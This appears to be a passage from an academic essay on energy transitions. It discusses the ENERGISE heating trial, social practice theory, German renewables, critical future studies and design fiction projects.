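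Equipment also made a difference. Households that could adjust the heating only room by room lowered temperatures by an average of 1.3°C, compared with 0.5°C for those that could adjust it only for the whole home. This fits the theory, which counts materials as part of any practice. It also means that discussing norms may achieve little in buildings where residents can't adjust the heating in individual rooms.

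The main objection to social practice theory is that nobody can say exactly where one practice ends and another begins, which makes it difficult to design a policy around practices or measure its effects. ENERGISE had this problem. Some Danish participants stayed longer in hot showers to keep warm, several households lit wood stoves, and a Finnish family bought or found a heating mat for its gecko. Others washed more by hand or thought about buying extra clothes. A full account of the energy saved would have to include all of this, and the theory has no rule for where to stop counting.

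Geels has argued that practice theory describes everyday life well but is less able to capture large transitions. The theorists Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker have warned against assuming that anyone can deliberately steer a transition. Both criticisms have some force. A trial in 306 homes cannot show how a country changes its habits, and the German purchase law had effects far beyond what was intended.

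Many researchers now combine the two approaches, whose evidence covers different subjects. Sahakian and colleagues suggest that renewables have largely added to existing energy supplies without replacing them. That is not true of German electricity, where coal and nuclear output fell substantially. But Wesche and Hendriks acknowledge that the fastest-spreading innovations, such as solar panels and electric cars, leave most of the existing system in place. Car sharing and whole-house insulation, which demand more of people, have remained small-scale. Practice theory helps to explain why. A driver can switch to an electric car and keep the same daily routine, but sharing a car means reorganising the day.

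### Critical future studies and design fiction

Critical future studies examines which futures a public culture can imagine and whose values those futures reflect. Goode and Godhe set out their version of the field in *Beyond Capitalist Realism* (2017). "Capitalist realism" is the writer Mark Fisher's phrase for the belief that there is no alternative to global capitalism. Futures research has traditionally prioritized experts, but Goode and Godhe also study films, advertisements and journalism, because these influence what the public hopes for and fears. They do not claim to be neutral, and they want a more democratic debate about the future.

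They distinguish between "present futures", which people project from today's point of view, and "future presents", which people's actions will help to produce. A present future can look inevitable because it extends what already exists. They suggest asking who would want to live in it, how society is supposed to get there, and who is promoting it and why. They mention Kurzweil's singularity as a future in which technology directs its own evolution and people are no longer in control. Raven had asked in 2011 who would benefit from that future.

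Such questions can reveal whose interests a prediction serves, but they cannot show that it is false. Goode and Godhe criticise the futurist Sohail Inayatullah for describing the present as merely the victory of one way of thinking over others, because economics, institutions and the natural world also sustain it.

The history of German electricity supports that caution. A guaranteed price, followed by a steep fall in the cost of solar panels, proved Merkel's forecast wrong, although the forecast looks like a failure of imagination that a wider public debate might have corrected. Imagination did play a part, because the activists who built early turbines had to believe in an alternative before there was much evidence for it.

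Design fiction involves making objects from an invented future to prompt debate and help people imagine alternatives. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who had published a story in Futurismic, coined the term in 2005, and the designer Julian Bleecker established the idea in a 2009 essay. The objects are often mundane, such as a user manual, a catalogue or a newspaper, and the audience has to work out what kind of society would need them.

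In 2013 the studio Extrapolation Factory put invented products among the real ones on the shelves of a convenience store. Customers discussed them, and some bought their favourites for a few dollars. In a British project in 2015, designers followed workshops with older people by creating Soulaje, a wearable device that people could use to end their own lives. They wanted to start a conversation about death and freedom of choice, which many people find hard to discuss in the abstract.

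Raven had published Adam Roberts's reviews of imaginary books at Futurismic, which were similar to design fiction. Design fiction also fits Raven's argument that science fiction is mainly a tool for examining the present, because a designer can learn a lot from people's reactions to a device that nobody will ever make.

It is much harder to tell whether a lively conversation in a shop will lead anyone to vote, buy or build differently. ENERGISE also used its socks and aprons to start discussions, but participants then lived in cooler homes for weeks, and researchers could measure the result. Nobody can run that kind of trial on a technology that does not exist. Design fiction does have the advantage of coming early, when a company or government can still drop an idea with little loss because there is no installed base to defend.
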